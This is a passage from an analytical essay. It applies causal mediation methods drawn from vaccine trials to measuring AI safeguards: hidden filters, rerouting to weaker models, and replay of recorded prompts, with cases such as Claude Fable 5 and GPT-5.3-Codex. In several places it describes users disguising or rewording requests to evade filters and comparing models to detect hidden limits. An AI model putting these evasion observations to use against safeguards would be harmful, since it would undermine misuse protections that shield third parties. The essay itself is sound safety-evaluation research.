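Many researchers respond to these difficulties by estimating the random version of the direct effect introduced earlier, usually called an interventional effect. Let G(0) be a behaviour drawn at random from how similar users behave without the safeguard. The interventional direct effect is

E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))].

The interventional effect needs no cross-world assumption, because the draw is unrelated to anything else about the person who receives it. When the safeguard changes no common cause, the mediation formula gives this effect correctly even if the cross-world assumption fails. In the example with practised users, the interventional effect is −450, the same value the formula gave.

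Interventional effects can also be estimated when the safeguard changes a measured common cause. In the trust example, we would assign disguised requests to a random 20% of users. With the safeguard on, half of these users would be distrustful, so harm would be 0.20 × (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%) = 5%, whichever story about trust is true. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) extends interventional effects to cases where some of these common causes are unmeasured.

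Positivity becomes more demanding, though. Trusting and distrustful users must each show the full range of behaviour, both with and without the safeguard. Nguyen and colleagues found that comparing Y(1, G(0)) with the misuse that actually occurs without the safeguard requires less. This matters in the trust example because no trusting user disguises a request without the safeguard.

The larger cost is that the question has changed. Yu and colleagues give a formula for how far the natural and interventional direct effects differ. With a randomised safeguard and a choice between plain and disguised requests, the gap is

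NDE − interventional effect = Cov(B(0), D).

B(0) is 1 for users who would disguise a request without the filter and 0 for the others. D is how much more a user gains from disguising a request with the filter on than with it off. The covariance is positive if D is higher on average among users who would disguise a request even without the filter. In the example with practised users, it is 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.03, or 30 harmful outputs per 1,000 users, which is the difference between −420 and −450.

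Miles found a deeper problem with the corresponding indirect effect, which can be non-zero even if the treatment's effect on the mediator changes nobody's outcome. Suppose half of a chatbot's users start disguising their requests when a filter is added, but their disguises never work. The other half would succeed with a disguise but never use one, and plain requests always fail. No harmful output results from anyone's change in behaviour. But if we gave everyone a randomly drawn behaviour, half of the second group would disguise their requests and succeed, so the interventional indirect effect would be +25 percentage points.

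If the company could tell the two groups apart beforehand, it could draw behaviour separately within each, and the false effect would disappear. Miles proves that the problem can remain when the groups differ in something the treatment affects. Supporters of interventional effects had argued that the problem would arise only in "extremely unusual settings". Miles replies that ruling it out requires a further assumption, and that even with that assumption the estimate could have the wrong sign.

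Nabi and Benkeser add that nobody is likely to carry out the intervention these effects describe. Doctors rarely assign a patient's intermediate outcomes at random, and no company would assign wording to its users that way. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024) accepts Miles's criticism but argues that the effects can still be informative about a population as a whole. For a safeguard, these effects summarize a group of similar users reasonably well, but do so poorly when a few skilled people do most of the harm.

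### Splitting the safeguard in two

Robins and colleagues prefer to divide the treatment instead of intervening on the mediator. They illustrate this with an example based on Pearl's argument for natural direct effects. Suppose a trial has compared people who smoke with people who quit, and a nicotine-free cigarette is about to go on sale. Suppose also nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the smoke does not affect blood pressure. If blood pressure and heart attacks have no unmeasured common cause, the mediation formula predicts how many heart attacks smokers of the new cigarette will have, even though nobody in the trial smoked one.

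This is a separable effect. It involves no cross-world quantities, because a person really can inhale the smoke without the nicotine. Once the cigarette is on sale, researchers can test the prediction with an ordinary randomised trial.

A safeguard could similarly have a blocking part, K, and a part that users notice, M. Normally both are on or both are off. The separable direct effect is

E[Y(K=1, M=0)] − E[Y(K=0, M=0)],

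which is the effect of blocking requests without letting users know. It equals the natural direct effect if M affects misuse only through behaviour and K does not affect behaviour at all. Nabi and Benkeser think such stories are most credible in carefully engineered settings, such as a vaccine with separate ingredients for producing immunity and side effects. A filter and its notice are separate pieces of software, so a company could switch off the notice and test the result.

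But users who get poor answers may still reword their questions, so K can still affect behaviour. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) notes that separable effects remain well defined even when the conditions for calculating them fail, as long as the separate components are well defined. The effect of a hidden filter would therefore still be meaningful, but it would include the effect of whatever users did in response to poor answers.

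Even if we split the safeguard, we still need to account for users' intent and other common causes of behaviour and misuse when we predict a hidden filter's effect from a trial of a visible one. A company that runs the hidden filter avoids this problem because it doesn't have to compare users by how they behaved.

The separable approach has drawn a criticism like the one Miles made of interventional effects. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) shows that, under assumptions researchers can more easily check, the separable indirect effect can be nonzero even when there is no mediation. The natural indirect effect is always zero in that case, which is why the paper calls it "the most standard measure of indirect effect". Researchers therefore seem to have to choose between effects that are easier to test and an effect that describes mediation more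 faithfully.

Some treatments can't be split. In *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?*, the statistician Zhao imagines a disease caused by a single mutation. A scientist finds that the mutation has little effect through one protein but a large effect through another, and designs a drug that targets the second pathway. The analysis is useful even though nobody can divide the mutation into parts. A model trained to refuse is similar, because the same reply both withholds the help and tells the user that the model has refused.

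Zhao later derived a more precise result in *Bounding the approximate interventionist direct effect using causal mediation analysis*. Suppose the treatment's direct effect passes entirely through something unobserved, which we can call A*. If A* is independent of the mediator among people with the same treatment, and the treatment affects the outcome only through A* and the mediator, then

direct effect of A* = mediation formula ÷ [P(A*=1 | A=1) − P(A*=1 | A=0)].

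The denominator is at most 1 in absolute value, so the usual formula gives a lower limit on the size of the direct effect of A*.

Zhao does not discuss safeguards, but this result could apply to a filter that has outages. Let A* be 1 when the filter is actually running. Suppose it runs for 80% of requests from users who are meant to have it and for none from the others. If the mediation formula gives −0.40, the effect of a filter that always runs is −0.40 ÷ 0.80 = −0.50. This works only if outages are unrelated to how users word their requests. Some disguised requests are long or unusual, so if the filter tends to crash on such prompts, A* depends on behaviour and the result no longer applies.

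## What would an experiment with a hidden safeguard measure?

Participants in vaccine trials usually aren't told whether they got the vaccine or a placebo, an injection that does nothing against the disease. This blinding is meant to stop people from behaving differently because they know they are protected. A company could similarly switch on a filter for a random half of its users without saying who has it. But this may not measure the natural direct effect, because people who are unsure whether they face a filter may not behave like people who know they don't.

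### The vaccine and the message about it

*Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski, 2023) uses separate variables for the injection, A, and the message about it, M. A is 1 for the vaccine and 0 for the placebo. M is 1 if people hear that they got the vaccine, 0 if they hear that they didn't, and −1 if they hear only that the trial is blinded. Outside trials, A and M always match.

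| Comparison | In symbols | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded trial | E[Y(A=1, M=−1)] − E[Y(A=0, M=−1)] | The vaccine's effect on people who are unsure what they got |
| Ordinary vaccination | E[Y(A=1, M=1)] − E[Y(A=0, M=0)] | The total effect |
| Same message, different injection | E[Y(A=1, M=m)] − E[Y(A=0, M=m)] | The vaccine's effect in the body |
| Same injection, different message | E[Y(A=a, M=1)] − E[Y(A=a, M=0)] | The effect of thinking one is vaccinated |

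A blinded trial with two groups gives only the first of these. A trial with four groups would give the other three because it randomizes the injection and the message separately, but half of its participants would hear something false. Researchers have used this design to study nausea treatments, nicotine, alcohol and caffeine, but Stensrud and colleagues know of no vaccine trial that has used it. They consider it ethically problematic because people who wrongly think they are vaccinated may take more risks.

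The third comparison with m = 0 matters most here. It equals the natural direct effect if the message affects disease only through behaviour and the injection itself doesn't change behaviour. It is also a separable effect of the kind described in the previous section.

Stensrud and colleagues use a simulation based on a real flu-vaccine trial in children to show how far these effects can differ. In that trial, 17% of the placebo group and 9% of the vaccine group caught the flu strain in question, so the vaccine was 47% effective. The other rows depend on invented figures for what participants believed and how they acted on those beliefs.

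| What participants hear | Infected, placebo | Infected, vaccine | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the trial is blinded | 17.0% | 9.0% | 47% |
| That they are unvaccinated | 14.0% | 8.4% | 40% |
| That they are vaccinated | 24.4% | 9.8% | 60% |

Total effectiveness compares people who know they are vaccinated with people who know they are not, which gives 1 − 9.8/14.0 = 30%. The same vaccine is therefore 30%, 40%, 47% or 60% effective, depending on what people are told. The blinded figure is higher than the 40% partly because some people in the placebo group think they are protected. In the simulation 29% of them do, so the placebo group's infection rate is 0.71 × 14.0% + 0.29 × 24.4% = 17%.

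### Asking participants what they believe

Researchers may be able to recover the four-arm results from an ordinary blinded trial by asking each participant which injection they think they got. Let W be 1 if they think it was the vaccine and 0 if they think it was the placebo, and let X be what researchers recorded about them beforehand. Stensrud and colleagues prove that

E[Y(A=a, M=m)] = Σ over x of E[Y | A=a, W=m, X=x] × P(X=x).

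For example, to find out what would happen to vaccinated people who heard that they were unvaccinated, researchers look at vaccinated people who already think so. The formula needs three assumptions:

- People would believe the message in a four-arm trial.
- Among people with the same injection, belief and records, the message is unrelated to the outcome. This fails if an unrecorded trait affects both what people believe and whether they fall ill.
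- For every kind of record, each arm includes some people who hold each belief.

Unlike the mediation formula, this formula doesn't require measuring behaviour, such as how many people each participant met. However, it does assume that no unmeasured factor affects both belief and the outcome, just as the mediation formula assumes for behaviour and the outcome.

Side effects can break the second assumption. Half of the vaccinated children in the flu trial had pain or soreness where the needle went in, compared with 21% of the placebo group, and a sore arm is a good clue. If frail people are more likely to get both a sore arm and the flu, belief and illness share a cause. Researchers can correct for this by recording the side effect, S, and using

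E[Y(A=a, M=m)] = Σ over s and x of E[Y | A=a, S=s, W=m, X=x] × P(S=s | A=a, X=x) × P(X=x).

In 1,000 simulated trials of the original size, estimates of total effectiveness averaged 27%, compared with a true value of 30%. With ten times as many participants, the average was 29%.

Comparing people with the same belief can give misleading results without such corrections. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* (Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) discusses an analysis of MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress. Most people can tell whether they have taken MDMA, so a consultant to the manufacturer split the results by what patients thought they had received. Patients who took the control but thought it was MDMA may be unusually hopeful, while those who took MDMA don't need to be hopeful to recognise it. The comparison then mixes the drug's effect with the effect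 of hopefulness. Loewinger and colleagues simulated a beneficial treatment that looked harmful when analysed this way.

### When belief and outcome share a cause

Optimists may assume that they got the real vaccine and may also go out more. Axelrod, Obolski and Nevo (2025), in *Nonparametric bounds for vaccine effects in randomized trials*, allow for unmeasured traits such as optimism. Instead of a single estimate, they calculate bounds, a range that must contain the true effect.

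Suppose we want to know how many vaccinated people would fall ill if they heard that they were unvaccinated. For those who already think so, we can use what happened to them. For the others, the answer could be anything from none to all. In general,

P(Y=1, W=m | A=a) ≤ E[Y(A=a, M=m)] ≤ P(Y=1, W=m | A=a) + P(W≠m | A=a).

The gap between the two limits is the share of people who hold the other belief, which is often large. Axelrod and colleagues narrow it by also assuming that the hidden trait affects belief and infection in the same direction, as optimism might. They further assume that hearing "you are vaccinated" does not lower the average risk of infection, whichever injection people got. In the flu example, these assumptions put effectiveness among people who hear that they are unvaccinated between 1 − 9.0/14.0 = 36% and 1 − 8.4/17.0 = 51%.

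Axelrod and colleagues also tried the method on ENSEMBLE2, a COVID-19 vaccine trial in which 57% of vaccinated participants and 23% of the placebo group reported reactions such as a sore arm. Nobody had asked participants what they believed, so the researchers had to simulate the answers. With both assumptions, the total effectiveness lay between 20% and 39%, before allowing for sampling error. Without the assumption about the message, the bounds ran from below zero to nearly 100%, so it was impossible to tell from them whether the vaccine worked.

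### Crossing a filter with a notice

None of this work concerns AI, but the four-arm design is easy to apply to it in principle. For each account, a company would decide at random whether the filter acts and, separately, whether to tell the user that there is one. In the earlier example of a filter that people learn to evade, average misuse would be 0.49 with neither, 0.075 with the filter alone, 0.44 with the notice alone and 0.20 with both. The natural direct effect is the difference between the filter alone and neither, −0.415. The total effect is the difference between both and neither, −0.29. Differences in users' intent don't bias either figure.

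A company whose filter sends flagged requests to a weaker model could run the arm with only a notice. The classifier would flag a request as usual and the user would see a label naming the weaker model, but the stronger model would write the answer.

Making people believe that there is no filter is harder. If the experimenters say nothing, anyone who has used another chatbot will expect some filtering. If they say "there is no filter", a person planning a crime could take it for a trap. Loewinger and colleagues describe a similar problem with messages meant to raise or lower patients' hopes. If a message doesn't fully control what people expect, comparing groups that got the same message is still informative, but it doesn't give the effect at one fixed expectation.

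Users also talk to each other, and someone who learns to evade a filter can post the method online for users in every arm. This could violate Stensrud and colleagues' assumption that trial participants barely affect one another. Assigning everyone in an organisation to the same arm would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Why uncertainty changes the answer

Now suppose the company tells everyone that a filter may or may not be active. In both groups, 40% of users think it is, and 60% of those disguise their requests. The remaining users think it isn't, and 10% of them disguise their requests, just as they would without a filter. Overall, 30% of requests are disguised. With the same chances of success as before, average misuse is

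- 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.47 without the filter
- 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125 with it.

The blinded effect here is −0.345, between the natural direct effect (−0.415) and the total effect (−0.29). It doesn't always fall between the two. In the flu simulation, the vaccine prevents 8.0 infections per 100 people in the blinded trial, which is more than both the natural direct effect (5.6) and the total effect (4.2).

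The blinded effect would equal the natural direct effect if unsure users behaved as they would without a filter, or if the filter worked equally well however people behaved. Stensrud and colleagues illustrate the second case with a vaccine example in which feeling protected doubles everyone's risk, vaccinated or not. The vaccine's effectiveness is then the same whatever people are told, as long as blinding holds. A filter is unlikely to work equally well on all kinds of requests. The one in this example stops 90% of the plain requests that would have succeeded but only 25% of the disguised ones.

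Asking users what they believe could fix this. Among users who think there is no filter, average misuse is 0.49 without the filter and 0.075 with it, which gives the correct difference of −0.415. But this works only if nothing unmeasured affects both belief and misuse. Experience probably affects both, by making misusers more suspicious and better at evasion.

Without that assumption, the bounds are very wide. With the filter on, misuse among people who heard that there was none would be between 0.6 × 0.075 = 0.045 and 0.445. With the filter off, it would be between 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.294 and 0.694. The direct effect could then be anywhere from −0.649 to +0.151. This range is 0.8 wide because 40% of users in each group suspect a filter. If only 5% did, it would be 0.1 wide, so belief data are most useful when very few users suspect a filter.

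The assumption that narrows the vaccine bounds doesn't suit this filter. It requires the message to change misuse in the same direction whether the filter is on or off, but here a notice raises misuse from 0.075 to 0.20 when the filter is on and lowers it from 0.49 to 0.44 when it is off. In Axelrod and colleagues' simulations, the bounds held under mild violations of this assumption but not under larger ones.

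A chatbot company can read users' prompts, which gives it an advantage over vaccine researchers, who can rarely measure how much each participant was exposed to a disease. If users with a hidden filter start to word their requests differently from users without one, the filter is changing behaviour and the experiment no longer isolates its direct effect. Asking users about their beliefs may make them suspicious, and those with bad intentions may lie.

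### What gives a hidden safeguard away

An outright block can't stay hidden after it first acts, because the user gets a refusal, an error or nothing at all. The belief question can't help at that point either, because the formula needs blocked users who still think there is no filter, and there may not be any.

A safeguard that weakens answers is easier to miss, because chatbots often give disappointing answers for other reasons. Monitoring can stay completely hidden, but it has no direct effect on misuse until someone acts on what the monitor finds.

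Even users who never suspect a safeguard may respond to its results. Loewinger and colleagues simulate a trial of a chlamydia vaccine among students, with no side effects and perfect blinding. The vaccine halves the risk of infection at each exposure. Students who test positive are frightened and have less unprotected sex for a while. Unvaccinated students test positive more often, so they become more careful than vaccinated ones. The trial therefore makes the vaccine look weaker than it is, even though no student has guessed which injection they got.

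A hidden filter could have the same problem, because people whose requests fail have a reason to reword them. Suppose that after a few weeks 30% of users with the hidden filter disguise their requests, while 10% of users without it still do. Misuse is then 0.125 with the filter and 0.49 without it, a difference of −0.365 instead of −0.415. The company could avoid this by counting only each user's first flagged request, because the user has had no filtering to react to before then, but the result would apply only to first attempts.

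### Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with a real hidden safeguard, a limit on help with AI development. According to the original system card, the company's report on the model's safety, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it, without switching to another model. Anthropic expected to affect 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

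People who had read the system card knew that Anthropic's hidden safeguard might weaken their answers, but not whether it had weakened a particular one. In the vaccine notation, their message was −1, not 0. Most users had presumably not read the 319-page document, but *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism spread on social media within hours of the release. Users' beliefs about the safeguard may therefore have changed a lot in one day.

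Anthropic apologised on 10 June. Its revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, says that these requests now go to Claude Opus 4.8 and that users of the app see which model answered. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the hidden version also defaulted to a less capable model, but the original system card rules this out. Anthropic therefore changed both the notice and the way the safeguard worked, so any change in what users did afterwards could have come from either.

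Anthropic hid the safeguard partly because of how users adapt. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said invisible ones "can be targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives (harmless requests that the safeguard affects by mistake).

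The argument is plausible. If users see a notice every time they trigger the safeguard, they can try different wordings until one works. To stop them, the company has to make the safeguard cover more requests, including more harmless ones. A user who gets a mediocre answer and no notice learns much less. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives after the change, as we would expect if the argument is right.

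But Anthropic has not published false-positive rates for the two versions, so we can't check how much narrower the hidden one was. The 0.03% estimate counts all affected traffic, harmless or not. Anthropic's visible safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure isn't comparable because it covers other topics and measures a share of sessions, not traffic. Users can also probe a hidden safeguard by sending the same task to several models and comparing the answers, though this takes more work.

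Hiding a safeguard also makes its mistakes harder to find. Someone who sees a notice on a harmless request can complain or reword the request, but someone who gets a quietly weakened answer may just think the model is bad at the task. A company could therefore receive few complaints about a hidden safeguard that makes many mistakes.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had a similar problem four months earlier. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, said that classifiers would look for suspicious activity on the company's new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and that people doing security work "may be impacted". It didn't say that OpenAI would send some requests to an older model.

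A week later, a user in the Hacker News discussion *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* posted a log in which the older GPT-5.2 had answered. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone quoted what appears to be a company statement that it planned to add notices telling users about the rerouting. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April a notice appeared in the app and the command-line tool.

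The rerouting was never well hidden, because the log recorded which model answered. The Hacker News user also claimed he or she could quickly detect the switch from the model's behaviour. People who write code with a model all day may notice a substitution that a casual user would miss, so a safeguard can be hidden from only some users.

Neither case was an experiment. Both companies applied the safeguard to requests that looked suspicious, so comparing affected users with unaffected ones would mostly show how those groups differ. But either company could have run a useful experiment when it introduced notices, by sending all flagged requests to the same weaker model and showing the notice to a random half of the users. In the notation used for the filter, the difference between the two halves would be

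E[Y(A=1, M=1)] − E[Y(A=1, M=0)],

which equals the natural indirect effect if users without the notice behave as they would without the safeguard. This would show how much harm or good the notice does, and it would leave nobody without the safeguard.

### Is it acceptable to hide a safeguard?

The full four-arm design requires the company to lie to half of its users, and both lies could do harm. A false notice may frighten honest users away from a chatbot that would have helped them. A false assurance that there is no filter may lead users to rely on answers that the company has deliberately made worse. For example, a programmer who asks whether some code is secure could get a weakened answer, believe it and release software with a serious flaw. Fable 5's critics objected to much the same thing. According to Goldman, they felt that a tool should either do what it was asked or tell the user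 it wouldn't.

Researchers can sometimes change what people expect without telling an outright lie. Loewinger and colleagues suggest giving some patients fish oil alongside a psychedelic drug and telling them that it may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect on depression. They think this may satisfy ethical concerns about deception because fish oil might affect the brain processes involved. A chatbot company could truthfully say, "We may send some requests to a weaker model without telling you which", and let people decide whether to take part.

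That is much easier to defend than a lie, but it leaves every participant unsure. The company would then measure the blinded effect, and would need belief data and all the assumptions described above to estimate the natural direct effect. People who agree to take part may also be more honest than those who refuse.

Users' consent isn't enough to justify turning off a safeguard for an experiment, because misuse mostly harms other people. Someone who gets a placebo in a vaccine trial has accepted a risk mainly to themselves, but if a chatbot without a filter helps a user make a sexual image of a classmate, the classmate never agreed to that risk. This is a strong reason not to switch off a safeguard for a control group when the possible harm is serious and the company already has good evidence that the safeguard works. Comparing a new filter with the old one would be safer, but it would only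 measure the difference between them.

Another option is to pay volunteers to try to get a harmless secret, such as a made-up password, out of a chatbot. Researchers could then run all four arms without endangering anyone and explain the deception afterwards. The experiment would show how well a filter handles plain and disguised requests. But it would be a poor guide to how many real users disguise their requests, give up or go elsewhere, because volunteers have different motives and skills from real misusers.

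Hiding a safeguard can also spoil later experiments. Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, said Anthropic's reversal did "not fully address the trust that has been broken". Users who have discovered one hidden safeguard may suspect others and disguise more of their requests even when no filter is in place. A later experiment would then measure the direct effect among warier users.

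## Can replaying recorded prompts isolate the direct effect?

If a company has kept prompts that people wrote when there was no filter, it can replay them later with the filter on and count the harmful answers that still get through. The prompts are B(0) and the filter is active, so the company observes Y(1, B(0)) directly, at least when Y counts the model's outputs. Vaccine researchers can't do this, because they can't rerun an unvaccinated person's meetings with that person vaccinated. Replay doesn't require deceiving users, and the harmful answers it produces never have to reach them.

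### An experiment with image generators

The clearest example so far is an experiment in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid people online to recreate a target picture by describing it to an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic fee. Each person was randomly assigned DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another AI model silently rewrote the prompts. Participants didn't know which they had. The analysis covers 1,893 participants.

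The researchers scored each picture by using an AI model to turn it and the target image into lists of numbers, then measuring how similar the two lists were. The same prompt produces a different picture each time, so they generated ten for each prompt and averaged the scores. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer.

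Jahani and colleagues ran both groups' prompts on both models to find out how much the prompts had contributed. The table gives each average score relative to the score for DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run on DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
| Run on DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

If A is the change of model and B is the prompts, the natural direct effect is 0.0084, about half of the improvement. The other half, 0.0079 before rounding, is the natural indirect effect, which came from people changing how they wrote their prompts.

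The split again depends on whether we change the prompts or the model first. The reverse replay, which ran DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2, showed a gain of only 0.0020, too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.56). If we change the prompts first, they account for about 12% of the improvement and the model for 88%. Jahani and colleagues' explanation is that detailed prompts help only if the model can follow them.

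The two halves are nearly equal in size, but the evidence for the model's half is much stronger (p < 0.00000001, against p = 0.024 for the prompts' half). We should expect this because the model's half compares each prompt's results on two systems, while the prompts' half compares different people. For the same reason, replay can estimate the direct effect among the people who wrote the prompts without a randomised trial. The trial is still needed to estimate the total effect, and therefore the indirect effect.

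The researchers also reran every prompt on its original model instead of using the scores from the experiment, because several weeks had passed and companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Comparing old scores with new ones could have mixed the effect of such changes with the effect of the upgrade.

This experiment studied capability rather than misuse. It took place in December 2023 and followed people who wanted the system to work, for less than half an hour. The researchers also dropped some prompts that had triggered a safety filter, which a study of safeguards would need most. We therefore can't use the half-and-half split to estimate how much of a filter's effect is direct. But the same design would work well for studying safeguards. A company could randomise a filter and then replay both groups' prompts with the filter on and off. This would give it all four averages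 that the four-arm experiment in the previous section was meant to produce, without telling anyone anything false.

### When replay gives the natural direct effect

Jahani and colleagues did not consider safeguards, so the argument here extends their method and is not a result they proved. Let H be everything the system receives from and about a user, and let U be the randomness in how the system chooses its words. If the outcome is a harmful output, we can write

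Y = g(A, H, U),

where g stands for whatever the system does. Suppose a company has the inputs of n users who had no safeguard, H(0). It runs each one through both versions of the system several times and calculates

(1/n) × Σ over users of [average of g(1, H(0), U) − average of g(0, H(0), U)].

With enough users, this approaches E[Y(1, B(0))] − E[Y(0, B(0))], the natural direct effect for the population those users represent, if three conditions hold.

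- **The company has recorded the full input.** This includes the developer's hidden instructions, earlier messages, uploaded files and search results. The replay also has to go through the whole system. DALL-E 3, for example, normally has GPT-4 rewrite a prompt before the image model sees it, and the researchers could reduce this rewriting but not stop it entirely.
- **The users faced no safeguard when they wrote the prompts.** They must not have believed that they faced one either. If they had already learned to get past an older filter, replay gives the new filter's effect on people with those habits. In the earlier filter example, that changed the direct effect from −0.415 to −0.275.
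- **The outcome depends only on the input, the system and sampling noise.** Nothing else about the user may affect whether the output counts as harmful.

Some safeguards need little or no replay. A warning that blocks nothing leaves g unchanged, so its direct effect on outputs is zero by definition. For a ban, the company goes through an account's messages in order, works out when the ban would have come, and removes everything after that. Opening a new account after a ban is a change in behaviour, so it belongs to the indirect effect.

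### What happens to intent

Unmeasured intent biased the mediation formula because users who asked plainly with the filter on were a different mix of people from those who asked plainly without it. Replay avoids this bias by running each person's words through both systems. A filter that uses only the words treats a murderer and a novelist alike if they send the same input, so intent can affect the result only through the text, which is already recorded.

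For the same reason, a replay doesn't need the cross-world assumption. In the earlier example with practised users, the mediation formula gave 50 harmful outputs when the true number was 80. Replaying those users' own prompts would give about 80, if their skill lies in how they word their prompts.

Users' intent matters again when the outcome is harm in the world. Suppose 200 malicious and 800 curious people each ask a chatbot for the same kind of help, and it answers all of them. Half of the malicious users, 100 people, go on to do harm. Replaying the 1,000 requests then shows that a filter would have blocked 600 of them.

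If the filter blocks 60% of each group, 80 malicious users still get an answer and 40 of them do harm, a reduction of 60. But malicious users may word their requests more carefully, so the filter might block 580 curious people and only 20 malicious ones. In that case, 90 people still do harm, a reduction of 10. The replay shows 600 blocked requests in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the company would have to know who was malicious, or at least how likely each person was to act on the answer.

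### Conversations that no longer make sense

Jahani and colleagues used an image generator that treated every prompt separately, and they told participants so. A chatbot's answers depend on the whole conversation, and its users write each message in response to the last answer. If the safeguard would have changed an answer, the user might have written different messages after it from the ones recorded.

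Suppose a user asks a chatbot without a filter for malicious software and gets it. In a second message, the user says the program crashes and asks for a fix. In a third, the user asks for a version that is harder to remove. The chatbot complies each time, so the conversation contains three harmful outputs. The company then replays the recorded messages with a filter that blocks the first answer. In the replay, the second and third messages refer to a program the user never received.

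The company can handle this in several ways. For the table, suppose that the filter would also block the third answer but let the repair through, because fixing a crash looks like ordinary programming. Suppose also that in 30% of simulations the user gets all three answers by rewording both blocked requests, and in the other 70% the user gives up after the first block.

| Method | Harmful outputs without the filter | Harmful outputs with it | Change |
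|---|---|---|---|
| Replay each turn with its recorded history | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Count only the first turn | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Stop at the first block | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Simulate the user after the block | 3 | 0.9 | −2.1 |

Replaying each turn with its recorded history is the easiest method, but it leaves one harmful output, which repairs a program the user would never have received. The recorded history can also influence the model's answers. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how well chatbots use software tools, scores each turn after a history of correct answers. It warns that models may imitate those answers and so perform better in later turns than they would in live use. By the same logic, a model might be more likely to give a harmful answer if the history already contains two of its own.

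Counting only the first turn avoids these problems because the safeguard hasn't yet affected the conversation. However, it misses users who start with a harmless question and work up to a harmful one, such as those who ask for malicious software piece by piece.

Stopping at the first block assumes that a blocked user gets nothing more from that conversation. This is reasonable when the later messages build on the blocked answer, but it overstates the filter's effect when they don't. If the third message had been a separate harmful request that the filter misses, a user whose behaviour hadn't changed would still have sent it, and the right figure would be −2 instead of −3. For a filter that ends the exchange, the best estimate of the direct effect probably comes from stopping at the first block and then checking for later messages that don't depend on the blocked answer. The first-turn figure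 is also useful to report because it depends on the fewest assumptions.

A study also has to specify what it means by "unchanged behaviour". If B is the list of messages a user sent, the record contains it. But B could also mean the user's way of responding to problems. This user responded by complaining and asking again, and might have treated a block as one more problem. The record shows only how that worked out when the chatbot complied.

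Other researchers who replay conversations limit their conclusions in similar ways. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) studies how a chatbot's earlier answers affect its later ones by changing the earlier answers while holding the user's messages fixed. It states that its effects exclude any later adaptation by the user. These effects therefore closely resemble a direct effect. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a health coach from its logs one turn at a time and does not claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations.

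### Simulated users

In a simulation, another AI model writes the user's next message, so the conversation can continue after a block. But a simulated user who rewords a blocked request is adapting to the safeguard. The −2.1 in the table is therefore an attempt to estimate the total effect, or at least the part that arises after the first message. A company that wants the natural direct effect would have to simulate someone who does not react to the safeguard, and it isn't obvious how such a person would answer a refusal.

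Even for the total effect, the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the simulated user matches real users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which tries to predict the results of live experiments on chatbots, notes that continuing a conversation can reveal failures that don't show at the current turn, but simulating the continuation adds its own errors. Its main test excludes simulated conversations.

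Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained otherwise identical chatbots by having them talk to different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. Training with a model that had only been told to play a user produced no detectable improvement; people preferred the trained chatbot to the original 51% of the time. When the simulator was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, people preferred the trained chatbot 58% of the time.

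Role-playing models tend to be too cooperative and to write too neatly. Their cooperativeness could be a serious flaw in a study of safeguards, because a simulated user might accept a refusal that a real misuser would try to get around, making the safeguard look better than it is. Fine-tuning on real conversations should help, but WildChat's users were talking to models that already refused some requests, and few of them were determined criminals. Suh and colleagues' test also measures whether a simulator is good for training chatbots, which is an easier standard to meet than predicting what people do after a block.

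*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) comes closer to what a safeguard study would need. It uses recordings of real sessions to simulate people who work with coding agents. One test measures whether the simulator can reproduce the real user's reply. Another replays a session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions that the user had objected to and one told to avoid them, and checks whether the simulated user favours the second. The second test is relevant because a safeguard changes what the system does, and a simulator could copy recorded replies very well but fail to react to such a change. But favouring the better agent shows only that the simulator reacts in the right direction. We would still need data on real users who had been blocked to check whether the simulator retries, leaves or gives up as often as they do.

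### Replay at OpenAI

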